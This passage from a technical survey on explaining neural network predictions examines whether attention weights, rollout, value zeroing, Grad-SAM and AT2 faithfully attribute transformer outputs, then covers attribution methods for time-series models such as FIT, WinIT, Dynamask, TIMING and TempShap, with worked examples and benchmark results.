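Despite the paper's title, the experiment provides no evidence about attention weights, because the network it used, VGG-16, has no attention layers. The heatmaps came from methods such as LIME, relevance propagation and averaged gradients. If anything, the results count against some of the methods that Bastings and Filippova prefer to attention, at least as an aid for non-experts looking at images. The experiment also tested whether the heatmaps were useful, not whether they were faithful, and a faithful heatmap can still be unhelpful.

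### Transformers with many layers and heads

A modern language model has far more attention weights than the classifiers in this dispute. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers and the 405B version has 16,128 in 126. Anyone who wants a single heatmap must select heads or average over them, and the highest weights are a poor guide to which heads to select. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews experiments in which removing some heads with high average weights barely hurt performance, while some less prominent heads proved critical.

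Attention mixes information between positions at every layer. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) disputes the common assumption that a position in a late layer still represents the word that entered there. If it doesn't, an attention weight from "dog" to "Labradoodle" in that layer may not describe a relation between those two words.

Another problem is that attention weights must add up to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that in almost every trained transformer, most of this weight goes to the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term *attention sink* for this.

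Sinks receive a large share of attention. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, found that the first token received an average of 46.7% of attention across the layers of one model, and 83% in a single layer. Barbero and colleagues found that 46% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B put more than 80% of their attention on the first token on average, as did 73% in the 70B version and 78% in the 405B version.

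Barbero and colleagues explain that an attention sink lets a head leave a token's vector almost unchanged. In one head they examined in Gemma 7B, the start marker's value vector was very small, so attending to it added little to the token's own vector. The head attended to the marker except when the previous token was an apostrophe, which made it active. They argue that this inactivity is useful because it keeps a deep network from blending its tokens together until they are hard to tell apart.

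A heatmap that includes the sink makes it look as if the model based its answer on a meaningless marker. Leaving out the marker and rescaling the other weights can be just as misleading. If a head gives 83% of its attention to the marker and 10% to "Paris", rescaling raises the share of "Paris" to 59%, so a nearly inactive head appears to focus mainly on that word.

Removing the marker doesn't measure its importance as evidence either. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with the marker always in first position. Deleting it raised the models' prediction error, measured as the average negative log-probability of the next token, from 2.69 to 7.56. The models depended on the marker to function, although it contained no information about the text.

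Sinks arise partly because attention weights must add up to 1, which also makes them look like percentages. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that no sinks appeared in models of up to 1 billion parameters when the researchers replaced softmax with a function whose weights need not add up to 1. Qiu and colleagues kept softmax but added a gate that can shrink a head's output, and the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

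In current language models, the attention that an instruction receives can also fail to predict its effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. Among the prompts where the model was most inclined to use the word, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model disobeyed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. In *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers inserted one of five messages into a model's context. Only one message affected the model's behaviour, and it was not the one that drew the most attention.

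Both studies averaged over heads, which could hide the effect of a few influential heads. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) replaces individual heads with simple programs and measures how the model's behaviour changes, so it does not rely on the weights. Other methods use the weights but add some of the information they lack, by following attention through the layers (rollout), accounting for the size of the value vectors, or weighting the heads, as AT2 does.

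## Scores built from attention across layers and heads

An attention matrix shows how one head in one layer distributes its weight over positions. It omits the other layers, the residual connections that carry each vector past the attention step, the value vectors that the weights multiply, and the feed-forward network, which transforms each position after attention and holds most of a layer's parameters. You et al. mention an earlier finding that transformers can perform surprisingly well with fixed attention patterns that ignore the input. This suggests that much of a model's predictive power comes from the parts that an attention matrix omits.

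### Following attention through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed *attention rollout*, which combines the attention matrices of all layers. They average the heads in each layer $l$ into a single matrix $\bar{A}^{(l)}$. To represent the residual connection, they average this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, in which each position keeps only its own content. They then multiply the results:

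$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} \bar{A}^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

Row $i$ of $R$ gives each input token's estimated share of the final vector at position $i$.

Suppose a model has two tokens and two layers, and the first token can attend only to itself. The second token attends to the first with weight 0.4 in layer 1 and 0.5 in layer 2. Averaging with the identity halves these weights to 0.2 and 0.25, so

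$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rollout attributes 0.4 of the second token's final vector to the first token. Of this, 0.25 enters in layer 2, and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 enters in layer 1 and remains. Some descriptions of rollout, including the one by You and colleagues, leave out the identity matrix. Omitting it would raise the figure from 0.4 to 0.7.

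The equal split between attention and the residual connection is an assumption, and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls it unjustified. If the residual connection supplied 90% of each new vector, the same attention weights would give the first token a score of only 0.09.

Now suppose that the first token's value vectors are nearly zero in both layers. Attention then adds almost nothing from the first token to the second. The first token's only effect is to take up weight that would otherwise go to other tokens. Rollout still gives the first token a score of 0.4 because it uses only the attention weights.

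Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They compared its scores with leave-one-out scores, which they obtained by replacing each word with an unknown-word marker. The rank correlation was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. But raw attention from the first layer reached 0.69, almost as high as rollout's. On DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, rollout's correlation with gradient scores was only slightly higher than raw attention's, at 0.13 compared with 0.09.

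They also proposed *attention flow*, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the largest flow from a position back to each input token. In the two-token example, the first token can receive 0.25 through layer 2 and another 0.2 through layer 1, a total of 0.45. Flow matched leave-one-out about as well as rollout did, but the computation it requires grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies the computation by 16.

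### What happens to rollout in deep models

Multiplying many attention matrices tends to make the rows of the product nearly identical. If every layer in the example gave the first token a weight of 0.5, the second token's share of its own final vector would be $0.75^L$ after $L$ layers. This share would be 0.56 after two layers, 0.06 after ten and 0.0001 after 32, the depth of Llama 3.1 8B. At that depth, rollout would attribute nearly all of the second token's final vector to the first token.

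Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measure this effect with half the largest total difference between any two rows of $R$. In the two-token example this number is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.6. When it is close to zero, the rows are nearly identical, so the scores hardly depend on which position is being explained. The number fell with depth in transformers they trained to predict people's age from metabolic measurements. They use rollout to describe how attention spreads through a model and advise against reading it as a faithful attribution of the prediction.

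In models that generate text, these scores are also biased toward the first tokens. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first tokens have more chances to receive attention. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this restriction and warned that rollout would need a correction to account for it. Attention sinks on the first token make the bias worse.

Rollout performs poorly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as this bias would suggest. Jantsch and colleagues measured the gap between keeping and removing the highest-scoring tokens. On factual sentence completion, rollout's gap was 2.5 points, below the 8.6 for random scores. On questions about a passage, its gap was 28.9, compared with 60.1 for the last token's attention weights in the last layer alone and 72.4 for those weights averaged across the layers. Since including the other layers helped, rollout's poor result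 comes from the way it combines them.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout also gives the same scores whichever class one wants to explain. A film review would get the same heatmap for "positive" and "negative". For generated text, *AtMan* (2023) describes an adaptation that appends the answer to the prompt and collects attention from the answer's positions, but it still does not use the probabilities that the model assigns. On a question-answering dataset, the adapted rollout scored 23.1 out of 100 for ranking the labelled evidence first. AtMan's own method, which weakens the attention to a token and measures the effect on the output, scored 73.7.

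### Including the value vectors

The missing value vectors have a simple partial remedy. A head adds $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ from token $j$ to token $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, use the length of this whole product as the score:

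$$a_{ij} = \lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert, \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V) W^O$$

In layer 2 of the example, suppose the transformed vectors have lengths of 0.02 for the first token and 1 for the second. Multiplying each length by an attention weight of 0.5 gives scores of 0.01 and 0.5. The first token receives half of the attention but only about 2% of the total score.

Kobayashi and colleagues found that in BERT, the marker that separates two passages received large attention weights, but its vectors tended to be short where its weights were high, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The correlation was only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors, which reduced their influence. The correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while attention weights were almost unrelated to how common a word was.

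The new scores also improved word alignment in a German-to-English translation model. In the best layer, the error rate against human alignments fell from 29.8% to 25.0%, slightly better than the 28.4% of fast_align, a dedicated alignment tool. Because this test measures agreement with human judgment, it is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

A vector's length doesn't capture its direction. The vectors (3, 0) and (−3, 0) both have length 3, but they cancel if a head adds them. A long vector may also point in a direction that doesn't affect later layers. Like the gradient's norm, length doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the prediction.

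### Value zeroing: running the rest of the layer

To include the feed-forward network, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* introduces *value zeroing*, which applies removal inside a single layer. For each token $j$, one replaces its value vector with zeros in every head, runs the rest of the layer, and measures how far the output at each position $i$ moves:

$$C_{ij} = \mathrm{dist}\big( \tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}, \, \tilde{x}_i \big)$$

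Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the layer's normal output, $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is its output when token $j$'s value vector is set to zero, and the distance is the cosine distance, which compares directions. The queries and keys don't change, so the attention weights stay the same. Deleting the whole token would also redistribute its attention weight, and the score would mix that effect with the loss of the value vector. In the two-token example, the first token's value vector is already almost zero, so zeroing it changes almost nothing and the token correctly gets a score near zero.

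In the experiments, BERT had to fill in words whose form depends on another word in the sentence, such as "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". Rollout combined each method's scores across the layers. The table gives the rank correlation between these combined scores and leave-one-out, for the original BERT and for a version trained further on the task.

| Score | Original BERT | After further training |
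|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Length of weighted value vectors | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| The same, with residual connection and first normalisation | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Including more of the layer's components didn't steadily improve the scores. Accounting for the residual connection and the first normalisation made the vector lengths misleading. Only value zeroing, which also includes the feed-forward network, did better than vector lengths alone.

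Even the best correlation is low, and zeroing every token in every layer takes roughly as much computation as running the model once per token. Leave-one-out takes about as much computation and measures the effect on the output directly. Value zeroing is therefore more useful for finding the layer in which one word affects another than for ranking words by their effect on a prediction. The experiments covered only BERT and two similar models, none of which generates text from left to right.

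### Multiplying attention by its gradient

None of the scores so far depends on the target. One can add the target $f$ by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of $f$ with respect to that weight:

$$a_j = \sum_{l, h, i} A^{(l,h)}_{ij} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^{(l,h)}_{ij}}$$

Here $h$ is the head and $l$ is the layer. The gradient accounts for the value vector and everything that happens after the head. In the earlier example, the three words have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their value vectors have effects of 0, −2 and 4 on the output. These effects are the gradients, so multiplying them by the weights gives 0, −0.6 and 0.4, which is exactly what each word contributes.

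*Grad-SAM* (2021) multiplies the attention maps of all heads and layers by the gradients of the model's output with respect to those maps, then sums the products. In a deep network the gradient is only a local slope, so the products are not exact contributions. Summing across layers also assumes that position $j$ in a late layer still represents the word that entered there. CP-LRP avoids this assumption by continuing backward to the input embeddings.

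### A test on recommendation models

Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, compared ten attribution methods on models that make predictions from a user's past choices. One task was to predict whether a user would watch a short video for at least 18 seconds, given their last 100 or 1,000 interactions. The other was to predict the next film from a history of 200.

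Masking part of a history can produce an input unlike the training data, so the researchers trained a second model with the same design on histories with a random 5% of the interactions masked. They computed scores on the first model, sorted the interactions into groups of 5% by score, and masked one group at a time in the second model. They then measured the correlation between a group's average score and the predicted probability after masking it. The best value is −1, because masking the most important interactions should leave the lowest probability.

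| Model | Method | Videos, 100 interactions | Videos, 1,000 interactions | Films, 200 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Integrated gradients | −0.972 | −0.908 | −0.952 |
| Plain transformer | Attention tracing | +0.930 | +0.178 | −0.951 |
| Plain transformer | Grad-SAM | −0.825 | −0.308 | −0.986 |
| SASRec | Attention tracing | +0.375 | +0.142 | −0.032 |
| SASRec | Grad-SAM | −0.948 | −0.983 | −0.904 |
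| BERT4Rec | Attention tracing | −0.746 | −0.529 | −0.944 |
| BERT4Rec | Grad-SAM | −0.881 | −0.923 | −0.961 |

SASRec and BERT4Rec are transformers designed for recommendation. Attention tracing is a form of rollout that starts from the last interaction. On the plain transformer with short video histories, attention tracing scored +0.930, almost the worst possible. Masking the interactions with the highest scores left the predicted probability higher than masking those with the lowest. One possible reason is that the model attended most to interactions that counted against the prediction. On the same type of model, the method scored −0.951 for films, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

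Integrated gradients stayed below −0.9 throughout, but Pandey and colleagues ran it only on the convolutional network and the attention methods only on transformers. The benchmark therefore doesn't show that integrated gradients would have beaten Grad-SAM on the same model. Comparing Grad-SAM with attention tracing is fairer, and Grad-SAM did better in all nine combinations of transformer and history length.

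Grad-SAM's weakest result came from the plain transformer with 1,000 interactions. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to softmax, which tends to spread attention evenly over long sequences. Softmax can't be the whole explanation, because SASRec and BERT4Rec also use it and scored below −0.9 at the same length. The plain transformer's results also didn't weaken steadily as sequences grew, going from −0.946 at 300 interactions to −0.368 at 500 and −0.666 at 750.

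These correlations are computed from probabilities averaged over all test histories, so even a correlation of −0.97 doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation for a particular user. The test also measures what the second model relies on, which may differ from what the first model used.

### AT2: learning which heads to trust

The weights of some attention heads are more useful for attribution than those of others. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) describe a model answering a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head attended to the three distances in the answer, while two others attended to unrelated words. Their five-step method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head from the effects of removing parts of the input.

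1. Collect about 2,000 prompts and the model's responses. For each sentence of a response, add up the attention that each head gives to each part of the prompt, and average over the sentence's tokens.
2. For each prompt, make 32 random removals, keeping each token with probability 1/2, and record the probability of the original sentence.
3. Give every head a coefficient $\theta_{lh}$, and score a part $s$ of the prompt as

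$$a_s = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh} \, \mathrm{Attn}_{lh}(s)$$

4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the tokens that remain correlate as closely as possible with the logits of the recorded probabilities.
5. For a new text, read the attention weights and apply the formula, without any removals.

Suppose one attention head gives two sentences weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Averaging the heads gives scores of 0.35 and 0.40, so the second sentence ranks slightly higher. If AT2 has learned coefficients of 5 for the first head and 0.2 for the second, the scores are 3.02 and 0.64, and the first sentence ranks clearly higher.

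Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with ContextCite-style surrogates, each fitted to a single text using 32 to 256 removals. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and question answering, and measured the top-5 drop and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 performed about as well as surrogates that used many removals. It consistently beat gradient norms and average attention, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. The results were similar when they attributed the answers of DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, to the reasoning it had written beforehand.

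Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes, as many as ContextCite uses for 2,000 texts at 32 passes each. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass and an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when it has to recompute the attention weights because a fast implementation of attention didn't store them.

The researchers also used AT2 to shorten the context in HotpotQA, a dataset where each question comes with several passages but needs only two. They kept the highest-scoring passages and asked the model again. Across 4,000 questions, this improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with surrogates fitted to 32 removals. AT2 had an advantage because its coefficients came from HotpotQA's training questions. Better answers are only indirect evidence of faithfulness. If an irrelevant passage caused a wrong answer, a faithful method should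 rank that passage first, and pruning would keep it.

### Learned coefficients on unfamiliar text

AT2's coefficients may not suit texts unlike those in its training set. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by learning one set of coefficients from the target task and another from a general collection of instructions, and the two sets performed similarly. Coefficients learned from single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

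This is encouraging, but the general collection consisted of summaries, information extraction and question answering, much like the tests. The experiments don't cover source code, other languages or malicious instructions planted in a document. A head that mattered little during training gets a small coefficient. If it becomes important for an unusual text, AT2 will underrate the words it attends to, and the error won't be visible in the scores. Coefficients are also specific to each model. The large ones were concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but spread across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

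AT2 uses one coefficient per head, so it can't correct for differences between tokens within a head. In the two-token example, it would still credit the first token in proportion to its attention weight, although that token's value vectors are nearly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also note that the scores leave out interactions between parts of the prompt, and that attention contributes to the whole next-token distribution. When a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both words, whichever one it then writes.

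### When attention-based scores are usable

Attention-based scores are most useful for narrowing down a long text. A lawyer with a 200-page contract could use AT2 to select ten clauses that may have influenced an answer, then remove those clauses one at a time and together. The effect of the removals on the answer, rather than the attention scores, would be the evidence for what the model relied on.

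Before relying on the scores, a user should compare them with random removals on the same model and on texts of similar kind and length. These conditions matter because, in the recommendation benchmark, both attention tracing and Grad-SAM went from useful to nearly useless or worse when the task, model or length changed. Without this check, rollout and average attention can describe where attention went, but they can't support a claim about why the model gave its answer.

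Low scores need particular caution. An AT2 score near zero is weak evidence that an applicant's name played no part in a bank's loan decision, because the name may have acted through a head with a small coefficient, or other details in the application may have carried the same information. Replacing the name and running the model once more tests the name's effect directly.

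## Time series: which variable mattered, and when

The input to a time-series model is usually a grid. Each row is a variable, each column is a time step, and each cell holds one reading $x_{i,t}$, such as a patient's heart rate at hour 20. Several of the experiments below use MIMIC-III, which contains the records of about 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. With 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory measurements over 48 hours, each patient's grid has 1,344 cells.

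The number of scores each cell needs depends on the model's task. If the model reads the whole grid and outputs one risk of death, each cell needs one score. Other models update the risk every hour, using only the readings so far. Low blood pressure at hour 10 may then affect the prediction at hour 11 but not at hour 30, so a score has to refer to the times of both the reading and the prediction. A forecasting model predicts several future values at once, and the prediction at each *horizon*, or distance into the future, can depend on different readings. An hourly forecast of heart rate over the next 24 hours needs 24 scores per cell, or 32,256 for the grid of 1,344 cells.

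### A benchmark with planted signals

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested ten attribution methods on 70 synthetic datasets. Each example was a grid of 50 variables by 50 time steps, and the researchers knew which cells carried the signal. They filled the grid with random values, then added 1 to the informative cells for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The informative cells formed a box in the middle of the grid, a box that moved between examples, or a narrow band covering a few variables or a few time steps. They trained recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks and reported results only for models that exceeded 95% accuracy.

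Most methods found the right time steps but gave high scores to almost every variable within them. For LSTMs, masking the highest-scoring cells did not clearly reduce accuracy more than masking random cells. The methods did better when Ismail and colleagues treated the same grids of time steps and variables as images and used an ordinary image network, or when they rearranged the data into a series with a single variable. Ismail and colleagues concluded that the methods fail to separate the time axis from the variable axis, but could not explain the mathematical cause.

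Their repair, *temporal saliency rescaling*, scores time steps first and variables afterwards. Let $R(X)$ be the attribution map from any existing method. One sets all the readings at time $t$ to zero, computes the map again and adds up the changes:

$$\Delta_t = \sum_{j,s} \big| R_{j,s}(X) - R_{j,s}(X_{\setminus t}) \big|$$

If a time step's $\Delta_t$ is above a threshold, repeating the procedure for each variable $i$ gives $\Delta_i$. The final score of a cell is $\Delta_t \times \Delta_i$.

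On a convolutional network for time series, the repair raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for plain gradients from 0.331 to 0.399 with the fixed box, and from 0.225 to 0.335 with the moving one. AUPRC is 1 when every informative cell ranks above every other cell, so the repaired maps were still poor. They also take much more computation, because each step and variable needs a new map. In the published pseudocode, masking a variable sets its whole row to zero, so the variable gets the same $\Delta_i$ at every hour. The product then can't show that heart rate mattered early and blood pressure late.

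Planted signals provide a known answer only if the model uses them. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, warns that a model may instead rely on an accidental difference between the classes, such as a difference in overall variability.

### Scoring the change since the last reading

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, designed a method for models that update their prediction at every step. Feature Importance in Time, or FIT, measures how much of the latest change in the prediction a single new reading explains:

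$$I(i,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big( p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}) \big) - \mathrm{KL}\big( p(y \mid X_{1:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{1:t-1}, x_{i,t}) \big)$$

Here $X_{1:t}$ is the grid up to time $t$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum P \log (P/Q)$ is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The formula gives the total change since the previous hour minus the change that remains unexplained after adding only reading $i$.

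Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 10% to 60% in an hour, and the divergence between the two predictions is 0.75. One of the new readings is for lactate, which builds up when tissues lack oxygen. If that reading alone would have raised the risk to 50%, the remaining divergence is 0.02, so lactate scores 0.75 − 0.02 = 0.73. If the new heart rate alone would have left the risk at 10%, heart rate scores 0. If the new heart rate alone would have lowered the risk to 5%, heart rate scores −0.39.

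The model can't run on one new reading, so FIT trains a generator to predict the other variables from the past and from reading $i$, and averages the model's output over several samples. This keeps the inputs realistic, but a variable that the model ignores can receive credit for predicting one that the model uses. Any replacement that fits the known readings has this drawback.

Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on MIMIC-III patients whose risk had changed sharply. They replaced each method's 50 highest-scoring readings with the previous values and measured the fall in AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived. AUROC fell by 0.133 for FIT, 0.095 for a form of leave-one-out with random replacements and 0.056 for integrated gradients. When the task was to predict treatments such as ventilation, however, it fell less for FIT (0.050) than for integrated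 gradients (0.068).

FIT credits a reading only for its effect on the prediction at the same time step. WinIT, which Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, also covers later predictions. To score variable $i$ at time $a$ for a prediction at a later time $b$, it compares two removals:

$$I(i,a,b) = \big\lVert P_b - Q_b^{[a,b]} \big\rVert_1 - \big\lVert P_b - Q_b^{[a+1,b]} \big\rVert_1$$

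$P_b$ is the model's original distribution over outcomes at time $b$, and $Q_b^{[a,b]}$ is the distribution after a generator replaces the values of variable $i$ from $a$ to $b$. Removing only the reading at $a$ would have little effect if the next readings contained nearly the same information. A cell's final score is the average over a window of predictions.

For example, suppose the predicted risk of death at hour 5 is 80%. It falls to 20% when the generator replaces lactate from hour 3 onwards, but only to 70% when it replaces lactate from hour 4 onwards. The absolute changes in probability, summed over death and survival, are 1.2 and 0.2. The score for the lactate reading at hour 3 is the difference between these sums, 1.0.

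Leung and colleagues compared FIT and WinIT on synthetic data in which a spike changes the label. When the label changed immediately, FIT reached an AUPRC of 0.80 and WinIT reached 1.00. When the change came two steps later, FIT fell to 0.002 and WinIT stayed at 0.996. WinIT's user has to choose a window long enough to cover the delay. On MIMIC-III, removing the 50 readings each method ranked highest lowered the AUROC by 0.099 for WinIT and 0.073 for FIT. The order of some other methods depended on how the test masked later readings.

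### Learning a mask over the grid

Another approach searches for a small set of cells that preserves the prediction, as some methods for graphs also do. In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) give each cell a mask value $m_{i,t}$ between 0 and 1. Their method, Dynamask, replaces a reading with a mixture of itself and a local average:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,t} = m_{i,t} \, x_{i,t} + (1 - m_{i,t}) \, \mu_{i,t}, \qquad \mu_{i,t} = \frac{1}{2W+1} \sum_{s=t-W}^{t+W} x_{i,s}$$

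Here $W$ sets how many neighbouring steps the average includes. Other versions blur the series or average only past values. Gradient descent then adjusts the mask to keep the model's output on the altered grid close to the original output.

A mask of ones would preserve the output perfectly, so Dynamask also controls how many cells stay. The user chooses a fraction $a$ of the cells, and the method adds the penalty

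$$\mathcal{L}_a = \big\lVert \mathrm{sort}(M) - r_a \big\rVert^2$$

where $r_a$ is a list of zeros followed by ones, with a fraction $a$ of ones. For four cells and $a = 0.5$, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). The mask values 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8 become (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) after sorting, which gives a penalty of 0.10. The penalty pushes the mask towards clear yes-or-no values, and a further optional term discourages abrupt changes over time.

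The resulting mask shows which cells are sufficient for the prediction, but not whether they raised or lowered it. Replacing a reading with the local average can also preserve part of an event. If heart rate goes from 82 to 140 and back to 84, the average of the three readings is 102, so even a mask value of 0 leaves part of the rise.

Extrmask (2023) learns the replacement values together with the mask, as Jang, Kim and Yang note in *TIMING* (2025). The user no longer has to choose a fixed replacement, but flexible replacements could supply evidence for the predicted class, and the mask would then leave out readings that the model had used. In *TimeSAE* (2026), Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues argue that methods like Dynamask and Extrmask still produce inputs unlike the training data and badly handle variables that depend on one another. TimeSAE explains predictions through learned patterns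 instead of masked cells.

### Keeping stretches of the series intact

With a zero baseline, integrated gradients scales down every value in the grid by the same factor, so its path passes through unrealistic inputs, as it does for text. Each reading also keeps the same ratio to its neighbours along the path, so the method can't show what happens when a trend disappears.

TIMING, the method proposed by Jang and colleagues, shrinks only randomly chosen stretches of the series and keeps everything else at its real value. Let $M_{i,t} = 1$ for the cells that shrink and 0 for the rest. The score is

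$$a_{i,t} = \mathbb{E}_M \left[ x_{i,t} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big( \alpha M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot x \big)}{\partial x_{i,t}} \, d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_{i,t} = 1 \right]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the grids cell by cell. By default, each mask combines 50 stretches of 10 to 48 steps. Drawing a new mask at each point on the path avoids computing the whole integral many times, and a MIMIC-III patient takes about 0.04 seconds.

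Unlike integrated gradients, TIMING doesn't guarantee completeness. In the earlier example $f = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs at 1, integrated gradients shrinks both inputs together and gives each 1/2. If $x_2$ keeps its real value while $x_1$ shrinks, $x_1$ gets the full 1. When the two cases are equally likely, TIMING gives each input 0.75, so the scores add up to 1.5 although the output changes by only 1. A user can rank the readings by these scores but can't present them as percentages of the prediction.

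### Shapley values for steps, variables and cells

TimeSHAP, a 2021 method for recurrent classifiers, estimates Shapley values for whole variables, whole time steps or single cells (one variable at one time step). *TempShap* (Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues, 2026) extends the cell-level approach to forecasts, with a separate score for each cell at each forecast horizon.

Scoring whole variables can give different results from scoring single cells, because removing a whole variable differs from removing some of its cells. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two nearly identical variables, comparing the credit the pair received with the accuracy lost when both were removed. Shapley values for single cells gave the pair 104% of this loss on average, while Shapley values for whole variables gave it 347%. Leave-one-out on single cells gave only 50%, since when a cell is removed from one variable,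 the other still supplies nearly the same information.

TempShap's default target is the forecast's accuracy. For a set $S$ of cells that keep their real values, with all others at their training means,

$$v_h(S) = -\big( Y_h - \hat{Y}_h(S) \big)^2$$

where $\hat{Y}_h(S)$ is the forecast for horizon $h$ and $Y_h$ is the value that later occurred. Suppose a model forecasts a heart rate of 140, the actual value turns out to be 100, and the forecast without one particular reading would have been 110. That reading was the main reason for the forecast of 140, but its leave-one-out score is −1,600 + 100 = −1,500, because it made the forecast worse. These scores help an engineer find harmful inputs. Someone who wants to justify the forecast itself should use the variant in which $v_h(S)$ is simply $\hat{Y}_h(S)$.

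TempShap estimates Shapley values by unmasking the cells of a fully masked grid in random orders, each paired with its reverse. One test dataset has 14 weather variables over 24 hours, or 336 cells, so each order takes 337 model runs. The published profiles use 32 pairs of orders, which take 21,568 runs per window. In a test with signals planted around steps 9.5 and 17.5 of the input, the scores centred on steps 9.7 and 17.0.

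*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) presents a faster way to relate past steps to forecast horizons. The method slides a window along the series and measures how far the model's internal vector moves at each step, a distance called *semantic flow*. A step's score is a running total of these movements, weighted by a formula that depends on the horizon. In a test on weather data that replaced the top-ranked steps with the mean, the forecast changed enough to count as a pass at 96.3% of horizons, compared with 64.8% for TimeSHAP and 48.5% for integrated gradients. The method took 15 seconds, TimeSHAP 133 and integrated gradients 259.

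Despite these results, semantic flow is weak evidence about an individual forecast. The differences between horizons come entirely from the weighting formula the researchers chose, not from the model. A running total of positive numbers never falls, so the method also ranks the past steps in the same order for every input. A good test result therefore shows that the model generally depends on steps at one end of the window, but doesn't explain why it made a particular forecast.

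### Two baselines, two rankings

All these methods except semantic flow need a value for a missing reading. The effect of choosing this value, the baseline, is easiest to see in a linear model, where leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values all give the same score, the weight times the difference between the reading and its baseline. Suppose that, at each of three hours, a model adds 0.05 to a patient's risk score for each heartbeat per minute and subtracts 0.2 for each percentage point of oxygen saturation. The training means are 80 beats per minute and 96%.

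| Reading | Value | Score, zero baseline | Score, mean baseline | Score, previous reading as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, hour 1 | 80 | 4.0 | 0 | – |
| Heart rate, hour 2 | 120 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Heart rate, hour 3 | 120 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Oxygen, hour 1 | 96 | −19.2 | 0 | – |
| Oxygen, hour 2 | 96 | −19.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Oxygen, hour 3 | 91 | −18.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

At hour 3, the mean baseline ranks heart rate above oxygen, and the previous-reading baseline reverses the order. Both rankings are correct, because the fast heart rate contributes more to the risk when compared with an average patient, but only the oxygen level has changed since the previous hour. The previous-reading baseline therefore hides a dangerous state that persists, such as a heart rate that stays at 120.

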